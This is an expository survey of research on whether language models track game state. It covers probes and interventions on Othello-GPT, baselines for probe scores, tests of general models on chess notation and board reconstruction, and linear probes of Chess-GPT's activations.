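# Do general language models track the state of a game? Experiments with chess notation, text adventures and described worlds

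## Game-trained networks, general language models and how a probe works

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The familiar ones are general pretrained models, which developers train on a broad mixture of web pages, books and computer code. Researchers have also trained much smaller networks of the same design on only the move lists of one board game. The best-known of these game-trained networks is Othello-GPT, which receives a list of Othello moves but no picture of the board. Researchers can still work out what lies on each square from the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, and can change the predicted moves by editing those numbers.

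Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) reported this result in *Emergent World Representations* and ended by asking whether a similar representation of the board would appear in language models whose training data merely include some game transcripts. The question also applies beyond games. A general pretrained model that reads a chess game, a text adventure or a story about objects in boxes might keep a record of the world state, the full set of facts true at that moment. It might instead rely on looser cues, such as which words tend to follow which. Either could produce fluent output, so researchers examine the model's internal workings.

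### A game of two moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc changes colour. Li and colleagues label each square with a letter for its row and a number for its column. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4, and Black moves first.

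Suppose Black plays C5, trapping the white disc on D5 and turning it black. White answers C4, which traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white. Column 5 now holds three black discs and column 4 three white ones, and Black can legally play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. The full game record, "C5 C4", does not include D4 or D5, the two squares that changed colour.

Before a network processes such a record, software splits it into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary. Othello-GPT has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. A general pretrained model has a far larger vocabulary of words and word fragments, and "C5" may be one token or two. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in Othello-GPT), and passes it through a stack of layers (eight in Othello-GPT). *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and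 Queloz, 2025) gives an accessible account of what a layer does. A layer's attention heads fetch information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron then works on the current token's vector alone. Both add their results to the running vector, called the residual stream.

After the last layer, the network converts this vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the token that came next. Othello-GPT is trained only on this task, next-token prediction, and is given neither the rules nor the board. Its main version learned from games of random legal moves, so the ideal prediction after "C5 C4" gives each of the five legal moves a probability of about one fifth.

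### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a fact about the world state from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. To build one for square D5, they run many games through Othello-GPT and save the residual stream at some layer after each move. A simple program labels each saved vector with the true content of D5. They train the probe on some of the labeled vectors and score it on the rest.

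For each possible answer, a linear probe multiplies each of the 512 numbers by a learned weight and adds up the products. It then picks the answer with the largest total. If the probe does well, the fact corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the further a vector points that way, the stronger the evidence for that answer. A non-linear probe adds a small hidden layer between the activations and the totals. It can find facts that the network stores in a more complex form, but it can also compute part of the answer itself. This is a concern in Othello because the move list determines the board exactly, so a sufficiently powerful probe could recover the moves from the activations and work out the position on its own.

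Even a very accurate linear probe shows only that the information is present in the activations. The network might compute it as a by-product and never use it. Researchers test whether the network uses it with an intervention. They change the activations partway through a run so that the probe's output for D4 switches from white to black, let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the predicted moves fit the altered board.

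### The board inside Othello-GPT

Li and colleagues trained the main version on 20 million games. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To check that it had not just memorised games, they trained another copy on data with no games that open with C5, the first move of the example above. This excluded a quarter of all possible games, and the second copy's error rate was 0.02%.

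Their linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. Non-linear probes reduced the error rate to 1.7%, and the researchers concluded that the network stores the board in an essentially non-linear form.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the difficulty to the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and it encodes a disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). In the two-move game, D5 is black after both C5 and C4, but it counts as "yours" after C5, when it is White's turn, and as "mine" after C4, when it is Black's. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, and a weighted sum cannot combine two facts in that way. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, a linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares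 correctly, compared with at most 75.0% for a linear probe for colours on the same network. A linear probe may therefore fail only because the researcher chose the wrong variable. This could also happen with a general model, where nobody knows the natural variables in advance.

The interventions are the stronger evidence. For example, changing D4 from white to black on the board after "C5 C4" makes D3 illegal for Black and makes B4 and F4 legal. If the predictions didn't change, they would contain three errors, wrongly including one move and leaving out two. No legal game can produce this altered board, since each side always has three discs after two moves.

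Li and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on reachable boards and 1,000 on unreachable ones. They used the probe's gradient to adjust the activations at the last token, from the fourth layer onward, until the probe's output matched the new board. Without these edits, the model's predictions had an average of 2.68 errors when compared with the altered boards for reachable positions and 2.59 for unreachable ones. The edits reduced these to 0.12 and 0.06. The unreachable boards matter most because the model could not have taken the right moves from a remembered game. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a multiple of the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and cut the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

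*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reviews later work that extended the reading and the editing to chess networks of the same kind, such as Chess-GPT.

### Five findings to look for elsewhere

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sorts the Othello evidence into three levels: the model makes legal moves, the board can be decoded from inside it, and editing that internal board changes its moves. Dividing the claim about the internal board more finely helps when comparing this evidence with results from general models.

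1. The state is decodable. A probe recovers facts that the input never mentions, such as the colour of D5.
2. It is linearly decodable, given suitable labels.
3. It is complete, so that the probes get the whole board right and not just most of its squares.
4. It is up to date after every move.
5. The network uses it in producing its output.

Othello-GPT meets some of these criteria better than others. To test completeness, Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where the probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest layer where the move predictions were right. From about move 30, the halfway point, correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Towards the end of the game, the probes failed more and more often to recover a correct board from any layer. The order in which correct moves and boards appeared changed little when the researchers required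 only 90% of the squares to be right, or only the squares that make a move legal.

They suspect that late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves, the network has simpler ways to find them. But edits to the network's internal board still worked on late positions, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating the board and then deriving legal moves from it, which fits the first half of a game better than the second.

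Li and colleagues sorted squares by how long they had been in their current state. Medium-sized probes did best on squares that had changed a moderate time ago, worse on those that had just changed, and somewhat worse on those that had changed long ago. Nanda and colleagues found another linear code for which discs the latest move had flipped. The network cannot track a whole game by applying these flips to the previous board each time, because a chain of 60 successive revisions would need about 60 layers and Othello-GPT has eight. The board decoded at each token is the current one, but how the network computes it remains an open question.

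That gap matters for general models. A model may use incremental tracking, updating a stored world state after each event, before anyone asks a question. Or it may use query-time retrieval, collecting the relevant facts from the earlier text only once it has the question. Experiments with Othello can hardly distinguish the two, because the question is the same after every move, namely which moves are legal now.

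### Why a general model might differ

Practically every prediction a game-trained network makes depends on the board, and its training includes no other task that would use its 25 million parameters. Each of the 20 million training games provides up to 60 predictions that a more accurate representation of the board can improve. Game records make up a small fraction of a general pretrained model's training text, and most of its predictions depend on grammar, topic and style. Even in a story about a room, the next word rarely depends on where every object is. Beckmann and Queloz explain that a network forms an internal feature when the distinction helps it to predict. By that reasoning, tracking a few facts about the scene would help a general model, but tracking all of them would add little. Critics have also pointed out that the full Othello board is exactly what a player needs to choose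 a legal move, so the game cannot be used to distinguish a model of the world from a policy for acting in it.

Most games on the web were played by people trying to win, and Othello-GPT does worse when trained on such games. Li and colleagues trained a second version on championship games. Its top predictions were illegal 5.17% of the time, and even non-linear probes got at least 9.4% of the squares wrong. Cao and colleagues cite a stronger objection from Vafa and colleagues, who found that a championship-trained network may predict a move after one opening and reject it after another, although both openings lead to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games did not treat identical boards differently in this way. It is hard to know how much of this comes from human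 play and how much from the small amount of data, since the championship set had only about 112,000 training games.

There are also reasons to expect transfer. General models are much larger, and some of their training text is harder to predict without keeping track of facts, as when a character opens a drawer that somebody emptied two pages earlier. Nanda and colleagues expected their results on linear probes to carry over to larger language models. General models do contain individual features. Beckmann and Queloz describe how researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and amplified it, which made the model describe itself as the bridge. That feature represents a fixed landmark, however, and their example of a model tracking a changing world is Othello-GPT, which was not trained on English text. Whether general models also track a changing world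 still needs to be tested.

### Controls

A probe's score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. In Li and colleagues' Othello data, for example, always answering "empty" gets 53% of squares right.

A stricter comparison is with an untrained network, which has the same design but random weights. Its layers still carry some information about which moves occurred, and a linear probe on one classified 73% of squares correctly, against 80% for the trained network on the same colour labels. The gap was much larger for non-linear probes, at about 75% against 98%. The untrained score also depends on how researchers run the comparison. Nanda and colleagues report at most 37%, a baseline so low that almost any probe would look good against it. They got 62% just by guessing the most common content for each square and move number, without using any activations.

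The no-change baseline measures how accurately one can predict the state while ignoring the events that alter it. If one replays "C5 C4" but skips the flips, only D4 and D5 come out wrong, and 62 of the 64 squares are right. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this over whole games with a classifier that received who had placed each disc and how long ago, but never simulated a flip. On the colour labels it scored 80% and a linear probe only 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network computes flips. On the "mine/yours" labels the no-flip classifier scored 81% and the linear probe 98.6%, which covers about 92% of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score. Garg concedes that a baseline that guessed at flips would come closer to the probe, but it would have to be far more accurate to match it.

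For a story about boxes, the equivalent baseline is to answer that everything is still where the first sentence put it. Interventions also need a no-change baseline, which here is the 2.68 errors in the unedited predictions.

Control labels test the probe rather than the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags and trained new probes on those. ELMo cannot have encoded the random labels, so a probe can score well on them only by memorising which word has which label. The linear probe got 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two were about equally accurate on the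 real tags, but the second was much better at memorising random labels, so its success is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes.

Pimentel and colleagues object to this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) because a plain lookup table with no learned parameters solves the random task for every word it has seen, which makes the task trivial in a way that language is not. Another precaution is to test the probe on items absent from its training data. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of letter counting, uses separate sets of words for training and testing, so a probe can't succeed by memorising the training words. For invented worlds, this would mean testing on new objects, or new combinations of objects and places.

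### Accuracy per square and for the whole board

Most of the figures so far measure accuracy per square. Whole-state accuracy, the share of cases in which every fact is right, is much stricter. If a probe is right on 99% of squares and its errors are independent, it has about a 53% chance of getting all 64 right (0.99^64). At 98.3% per square, the best result of the original non-linear probes, the same calculation gives 33%. At 99.6% it gives 77%, and at 95% less than 4%.

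Real errors are not independent, because a single misjudged move in Othello can make a whole line of discs wrong. When errors cluster on the same boards, more of the other boards are entirely correct. With 99% of squares right on average, the share of perfect boards could in principle be anywhere from 36%, if no board has more than one error, to 99%, if the bad boards are wrong on every square. Researchers have to count perfect boards directly to find where in that range a network falls.

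An average over squares also gives a lot of credit for easy ones. The four centre squares are never empty, many others stay empty for most of the game, and a typical move changes only a few. After "C5 C4", a board that leaves out the flips still has 97% of its squares right, but it would make D3, one of Black's five legal moves, illegal.

The size of the world also matters when comparing experiments. At 99% accuracy per fact, again assuming independent errors, every fact about a described room with five objects would be correct about 95% of the time, compared with 53% for an Othello board.

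## General models given chess games in PGN: legal moves and board reconstruction

People have published chess games online in a few standard text formats for decades, so a general pretrained model was almost certainly trained on many of them. Researchers can give such a model a game and ask for the next move or the full board position. These tests use only the model's answers, so they work on commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot inspect, but they give only indirect evidence about whether the model represents the board internally.

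### One opening in four notations

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column, from a to h, and a number for its row, counted from White's side. Suppose White and Black have each made three moves. The usual formats record them like this:

| Format | The same opening |
|---|---|
| SAN | e4, e5, Nf3, Nc6, d4, h6 |
| PGN | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. d4 h6 |
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 |
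| FEN | r1bqkbnr/pppp1pp1/2n4p/4p3/3PP3/5N2/PPP2PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 0 4 |

SAN gives the piece and the square it moves to, using N for knight, B for bishop and no letter for a pawn. It also marks captures (x), checks (+) and checkmate (#). UCI gives the starting and destination squares but not the piece. PGN records a whole game as a few header lines, with the players' names and the result, followed by the numbered SAN moves.

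FEN describes a single position rather than a whole game. It lists the rows of the board starting from Black's side, with capital letters for White's pieces, lowercase letters for Black's, and digits for runs of empty squares. The rest of the line gives the side to move, remaining castling rights, any square open to en passant (a special pawn capture), and two move counters.

Both ways of writing a move depend on the board. In this position "Nd2" would be ambiguous because either white knight can reach d2, so the player has to write Nbd2 or Nfd2. In UCI, "f1b5" doesn't name the piece, so the reader has to work out that a bishop stands on f1. Still, a chess record shows more of the position directly than an Othello record, which leaves out the flips. A chess piece that hasn't been captured usually stands where its last move put it. A model could therefore locate many pieces by query-time retrieval,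 looking up each piece's last move.

### Asking a model to finish a move

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, used UCI notation to test whether a network tracks the board, without training a probe. They gave the network the moves of a game, followed by only the starting square of the next move. After "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1", the next token should be a square that the bishop on f1 can reach (e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6). A network that predicts g2 has missed White's pawn there. A prediction of g1 suggests that the network has mistaken the bishop for another kind of piece, since a bishop cannot move sideways.

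A model could easily give a legal answer here from frequency alone, because the bishop on f1 often goes to b5 or c4 in ordinary games. The actual test used 1,000 game openings of 51 to 100 moves, none of which occurred in the training data. It also included prompts for pieces that the player was not about to move. In the position above, the prompt "f3" selects White's knight, and the legal answers are d2, g1, h4, g5 and e5.

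Toshniwal and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early general model, only on chess games. They inserted piece letters before some of the training moves so that they could prompt a network for where a piece stands, rather than where it can go. If White's knights are on f3 and b1, for example, the prompt "N" calls for either square. With 200,000 training games, the network always named the square of a movable piece of the right type. Its accuracy fell when the researchers restricted its access to earlier moves, which suggests that it gathers information from across the game record and does more than update a board stored at the previous move.

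A general model can take the test without retraining because the question is an unfinished line of text. BIG-bench, a collaborative collection of tasks for language models, includes a version that gives the model a game up to the starting square of the next move and asks for a legal destination. The method suits UCI better than PGN, where "4. B" doesn't specify which bishop moves and ten answers would be legal.

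### How gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played from PGN

In 2023, people found that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation, could play whole games respectably. They gave it the PGN record of a game in progress and took its continuation as the next move. *Deep Research Report* (2026), a web page that compiles ratings from other sources, puts its chess rating at about 1,800 Elo, the level of a good club player.

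Chat models of the period did much worse. According to The Spectator, ChatGPT's early chess was a run of simple blunders and illegal moves, and players often saw chat models lose track of the position after the opening.

The prompt format probably explains some of the difference. A PGN header followed by numbered moves looks like a record from a games database, where the next item is nearly always a legal move. In a conversation, a comment or an explanation is just as likely to follow. But the completion model and the chat models were also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

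The rating also doesn't show how the model chose its moves. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) attributes the model's play to memorised patterns, citing an analysis by Nicholas Carlini. The model can't have memorised whole games, because most games reach a new position fairly early. It could have learned many local regularities, such as where a rook usually stands after castling, and combined them with a partial representation of the board.

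### Notation and lists of legal moves

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of PGN on a more recent chat model, GPT-4.1. The model received the current position in FEN and had to choose a move without a list of the legal ones. Without the move history, 68.4% of its moves were legal, compared with 70.2% when the history was added in UCI and 75.4% when it was added in PGN. The share of its moves that the chess engine Stockfish ranked among the three best was 28.4% without the history, 26.2% with UCI and 34.5% with PGN. A familiar format therefore helps, but far less than the contrast between the models of 2023 would lead one to expect.

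Notation made a larger difference in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained small general models on chess puzzles by reinforcement learning. For each position, the model wrote eight answers, and a separate chess network scored the chosen moves by how likely they were to win. Training made the higher-scoring answers more probable. Each prompt contained the position and a list of all legal moves. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B learned to solve puzzles when the moves were in SAN but did much worse when they were in UCI. Replacing the FEN with the PGN record, or giving both, changed little.

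Hwang and colleagues suggest that SAN is more common in the models' training text. Another possible explanation is that a list of legal moves in SAN contains part of the answer, because SAN marks every capture, check and checkmate, and UCI does not. One of the paper's published prompts includes "Qg7#", where "#" marks checkmate, so a model could pick the winning move without using the board position. The small difference between FEN and PGN also fits this explanation, since a model that relies on the list needs the position less, whatever its format.

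When the researchers removed the list, the models learned nothing useful. The researchers take this as evidence that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess. The training method may also have contributed, because it relies on differences in score among the eight answers, and there may be none if all eight moves are illegal.

Other training can overcome this obstacle. Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on chess discussions collected for the fine-tuned model ChessGPT and on filtered games from their own tests, then applied reinforcement learning. When the model was not given a list of legal moves, its share of legal answers rose from 9.8% to 66.3% after the first stage and to 87.6% after the second.

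### Asking GPT-4o to write out the board

In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o could work out the board position from a game's moves. They took 10,000 games from the chess site Lichess, divided them into five groups of 2,000, and cut the games in each group to a different length, from 5 to 50 moves. They then gave GPT-4o each game in PGN and asked it to convert the game to FEN, a notation that records the position.

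Edit distance, the number of characters one has to insert, delete or replace to get the correct line, would have been a poor way to score the answers because some small errors matter far more than others. If the only mistake is a missing king, the edit distance can be 1 and more than 98% of the squares are right, but nobody can play chess from that position.

Their own score depends on which moves a board allows. A program plays m random legal moves from the model's predicted board, S′. The score p_m(S, S′) is the probability that the whole sequence is also legal from the true board, S. A companion score, r_m, draws the sequences from the true board and tests them on the predicted one.

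The opening above shows why m should be larger than 1. Suppose a model reconstructs the board correctly except that it misses Black's last move and leaves the pawn on h7. Every white move that is legal on this board is also legal on the true one, so p_1 is 1. The error appears only when Black replies. After White's a2a3, for example, Black has 32 legal moves on the predicted board. Three of them, h7h6, h7h5 and g8h6, are illegal on the true board, so a random reply is legal there with probability 29/32, or about 91%.

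Harang and colleagues used m = 4. To estimate small values without drawing very many complete sequences, they measured the share of moves that survive at each step and multiplied the shares together. p_4 averaged about 0.6 for the shortest games and fell to 0.015 for the longest.

If each move has the same chance p of being legal on the true board, then p_m = p^m. For the shortest games, p is the fourth root of 0.6, or about 0.88, so roughly one move in eight is illegal. For the longest, p is the fourth root of 0.015, or about 0.35, so about two moves in three are illegal. The average may hide large differences between boards, though. It would also be 0.015 if 1.5% of the boards were perfect and no sequence was legal throughout on any of the others.

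For comparison, the paper gives a value of about 0.0008 for random boards after five moves. It describes this as the probability of a legal next move but sets it beside GPT-4o's four-move score of 0.6. If it is also a four-move score, it corresponds to about 17% per move. GPT-4o scores far higher, but a random board is a weak baseline. A stronger one is a model that ignores the game and returns the starting position. In the opening above, 12 of White's 20 moves from the starting position are still legal after three moves by each side. If that 60% rate held for four moves, p_4 would be about 0.13. GPT-4o's 0.6 after five moves still looks like real tracking, but the result for long games is harder to judge without a baseline of the same length.

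Harang and colleagues also remark that the probability of a legal next move stays near one, but they give no figure. This is hard to reconcile with 0.35 per move. If most errors concerned the opponent's pieces, as with the pawn on h7, the first move could almost always be legal, but the other three would then have to be legal only about 25% of the time each. Or the remark may refer to moves that GPT-4o would choose if asked to play. That is a different test, because a player can choose a piece whose position is clear, while p_m uses moves sampled from the entire board.

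The comparison with edit distance supports the new score, but less strongly than the overall correlation suggests. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for complete agreement and 0 for no relation. Across all 10,000 games, tau between p_4 and closeness in edit distance was 0.69. Among games of equal length, it fell as the games got longer, until the two scores were almost unrelated. Much of the overall agreement therefore arises because both scores get worse in longer games. When a board is badly wrong, the number of wrong characters is a poor guide to how playable it is.

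### Playing without sight of the board

In the blindfold test by Liu and colleagues, the model sees a conversation that contains both players' moves, 47 turns on average, and has to give the next move instead of a FEN. The researchers compared its answers with those it gave for the same 1,000 positions when the prompt contained the board in FEN. The model did not get a list of legal moves in either case below.

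| Model | Legal moves, board given | Legal moves, blindfold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.4% | 77.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 64.2% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 (reasoning) | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 98.0% | 86.9% |

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before its answer. All four reasoning models in the table played fewer legal moves without the board, as one would expect if they use it. The other four models played at least as many legal moves without it. Still, the share of GPT-4.1's moves that were among Stockfish's top three fell from 29.3% to 20.2%.

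The researchers found a likely cause in the models' answers. Several of the models without long reasoning, including GPT-4.1, often moved the same piece twice in a row. In one game, GPT-4.1 moved a bishop from f1 to h3, and its next answer was h3e6. The latest destination square in the conversation probably holds one of the model's own pieces, so the model can move that piece while knowing little else about the board.

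For GPT-4.1, the conversations that led to legal and illegal moves were equally long on average. For DeepSeek-R1, Liu and colleagues report an average of 72 turns before legal moves and 112 before illegal ones, and for o3, 88 and 129. Longer games made board reconstruction harder for the models that attempted it, but had little effect on a habit of moving the most recently moved piece again.

In a separate test on 100 of these games, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the correct position 5% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 only 1%. An answer counted as correct only if the whole FEN was right, and many outputs had the wrong move counter at the end, so some wrong answers may contain a fairly good board. Both models played legal moves far more often, in over 40% of the blindfold positions.

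### Direct answers and written reasoning

Reasoning models can do much better when the task is shorter. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) tested 15 models on 3,500 chess questions. Three of its 50 tasks give a position in FEN and ask for the exact FEN after 1–5, 6–10 or 11–15 further moves in UCI. The model therefore only has to update a given board, not rebuild one from a whole game. These three tasks belong to a group of 11 on basic rules and positions, on which GPT-5 scored 97% overall with reasoning on.

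Small models failed at a similar task. Hwang and colleagues gave six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a FEN and one to five moves in SAN, and none ever produced the correct new position. GPT-5 is much larger and could also write out the intermediate steps, so it is unclear from this comparison whether size or the written steps made the difference.

Comparing the same model with its reasoning mode on and off is more informative. Across all ChessQA questions, turning the mode on raised GPT-5's score from 44.0% to 79.3%, DeepSeek V3.1's from 39.6% to 56.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 41.7% to 51.8%. GPT-5 wrote about 9,100 tokens per question with the mode on and about 1,200 with it off. Every model was told to analyse the question step by step even with the mode off, so the comparison is between more and less written reasoning. The scores also cover questions about tactics and strategy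 as well as the state of the board.

Liu and colleagues tested immediate answers by giving models the position and rejecting any output that contained reasoning. GPT-4.1 chose a legal move 74.0% of the time under this rule, slightly more than the 71.6% when it could reason first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did better without reasoning (75.2% against 68.4%), while DeepSeek-V3.1 did worse (56.3% against 63.7%). A short explanation before the answer therefore does not reliably increase the share of legal moves. The large improvements come from models trained to reason at length.

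Some of the remaining errors come from reading the board. Wen and colleagues found that even GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. When they added a plain list of the pieces and their squares to the FEN, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 24.1% to 31.0% on the whole benchmark, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 14.5% to 23.5%. A FEN uses digits to represent runs of empty squares, so a model has to count squares to locate a piece and can make a mistake before it tracks any moves.

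Results from whole games are less useful for separating these causes. *LLM Chess* (2025) also found a clear gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models, and many models had trouble completing games against a weak opponent. Ozsvald's *LLMs vs Chess* (January 2026) reported that GPT 5.2, Opus 4.5 and two other models each lost all six of their games to Stockfish at its lowest level. A player can lose every game while keeping perfect track of the pieces, so these losses are poor evidence about whether the models track the board.

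Aidan Cooper's PGN2FEN benchmark (2025) tests board tracking more directly. *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) describes it as giving general models a move sequence and requiring them to reconstruct the exact final position. Unlike the state-tracking tasks in ChessQA, this requires the model to build the board from the game's moves.

### What a legal move shows

A legal move is some evidence that a model tracks the state of the game, because the model has to pick one of its own pieces and a square that piece can reach. But it is weak evidence that the model tracks the whole board. Whether a bishop can play "h3e6" depends on the bishop's position, the squares along one diagonal and whether the move leaves the king in check, so the other pieces could be almost anywhere.

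Liu and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B for chess that chose a legal move 87.6% of the time when given the board in FEN, but correctly identified the piece on a particular square only 79.0% of the time. When it listed that piece's legal moves, only 52.6% of the moves it gave were correct, and it found about half of the legal moves that existed. Asking about a chosen square is a better test than letting the model choose any legal move. Toshniwal and colleagues similarly learned more by asking about pieces that the player was not going to move.

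An illegal move is equally hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 made illegal moves in 28.4% of positions even with the correct board in its prompt, which means that many of its errors cannot come from forgetting where the pieces are. It may misapply a rule or misread the board's FEN notation. Models can also fail on formatting. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, a small coding model, gave an acceptable legal move in only 59.3% of cases when it just had to copy one from the full list.

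Human games also make it hard to separate knowing the rules from knowing what usually happens. Walker and Lyons tested this with games in which both sides choose uniformly among the legal moves. These games follow the same rules but soon reach positions that people rarely produce. Walker and Lyons trained their networks only on chess. On human games, most differences between designs disappeared at about 18 million parameters. On random games of the same length, differences remained even among the largest networks tested, at about 43 million. Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o only human games, so its result of 0.6 after five moves may be partly due to familiar openings.

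A reasoning model can write down where the knights are, update that note move by move, and read its final answer from the text. A model that does this tracks the game, but part of the board state is in its output, so its activations need not hold the whole board at any one moment. Because the model starts these notes only after receiving the question, a correct FEN does not show that it kept the board up to date while processing the game.

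A model that writes a wrong FEN may still have an internal board. Harang and colleagues point out that the error may come from formatting or writing the answer. A model could represent most of the position well enough to choose a move but miscount the empty squares when it writes the FEN. To check for an internal board, researchers need access to the model's activations, which they have for game-trained networks such as Chess-GPT and for general models with public weights, but not for GPT-4o or o3.

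## Decoding the chessboard from a model's activations

Chess-GPT is the best point of comparison for chess probes of general models. Karvonen (2024) trained two versions of it from scratch for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using 16 million human games from Lichess, written in PGN. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. Each token is a single character, so "Nf3" takes three tokens. The only training task was predicting the next character.

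The larger version made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against Stockfish's weakest level, with a draw counting as half a win. Karvonen rates that level at about 1,300 Elo, which by the standard formula puts Chess-GPT at about 1,400. In a sample of 100 games, all had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn, so the network was not repeating memorized ones.

For each square, a linear probe chose among 13 options: empty, or one of six types of piece belonging to either side. The probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks. Karvonen does not report how often the probes got every square on a board right, but a minimum can be calculated from these figures. In the larger network, the probes averaged 0.26 wrong squares per board, so at least 74% of boards must be entirely correct.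 For the smaller network, the minimum is 42%.

Chess-GPT learned from about 120 times as many human games as the championship version of Othello-GPT. Its success suggests that the Othello network did poorly mainly because it had too little data, not because it learned from human games, although chess notation also reveals more of the position.

### Building the probe on PGN

Take the opening from the last section, as Chess-GPT receives it: "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 4."

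1. A chess program replays the game and records what stands on each square before each of White's moves.
2. The researcher runs the text through the network and saves the residual stream, a vector of 512 numbers, at the period after each move number.
3. For each square and each layer, a training algorithm fits a linear probe with 512 weights for each of the 13 answers.
4. The researcher scores the probe on new games. Karvonen used 10,000 games for training and another 10,000 for testing.

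The period is a good place to read the board state because both players have completed their last moves by then. Halfway through "Nf3", after the "f", the board state is unclear. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) add in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that some characters in a PGN record carry little information about the board.

It is also always White's turn at the periods. Nanda and colleagues had found that Othello-GPT encodes discs as "mine" or "yours", and Chess-GPT seems to do the same with pieces, so "mine" always means white at the periods. In Karvonen's earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), a single probe for white and black pieces, trained across both players' turns, reached only 86% accuracy. For Black's turns, Karvonen trained a second set of probes at the space after White's move.

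Separate probes for each player would also work on a network that simply encoded white and black, so the 99.6% doesn't show which code Chess-GPT uses. The 86% is better evidence, as is a result from the sparse autoencoders that Karvonen and Wright's group trained on Chess-GPT. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions without labels and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. One direction was active for knights on e2 and e7, which are mirror images of each other. The researchers interpret it as representing an opponent's knight one step from the opponent's back row, whichever colour the opponent has.

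The best layer for decoding the board differs between networks, so anyone probing a new model has to try every layer. Accuracy peaked at layer 6 in the 8-layer network, but the 16-layer network did not reach similar accuracy until layer 12. The deeper network therefore computes the board state later than it could.

### Pieces that have not moved

A period's place in the text roughly indicates how many moves the players have made, and early in a game most pieces are still on their starting squares. In the opening above, 26 of the 32 pieces have not moved. A probe that always predicted the starting position would get 81% of the squares right.

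Karvonen and colleagues therefore leave out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. They score the rest with F1, which combines the share of reported pieces that are really there with the share of real pieces that the decoder reports. F1 is 1 if both shares are 1, and close to 0 if either is close to 0. For the opening above, a decoder that reports the starting position scores 0.81 on all pieces and 0 on the six that have moved.

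They checked this rule on a dictionary trained on the first layer of Chess-GPT, where linear probes find very little of the board. The dictionary scored 0.01 with the exclusion and 0.52 without it. The higher score could easily be mistaken for evidence of a partial representation of the board.

The exclusion barely affects a probe that can recover the board position. On the sixth layer of the trained network, the linear probe's F1 fell only from 0.99 to 0.98. On an untrained network of the same design, it was 0.26 with the exclusion. The gap between the trained and untrained networks is therefore much wider than the difference between 99% and 75%.

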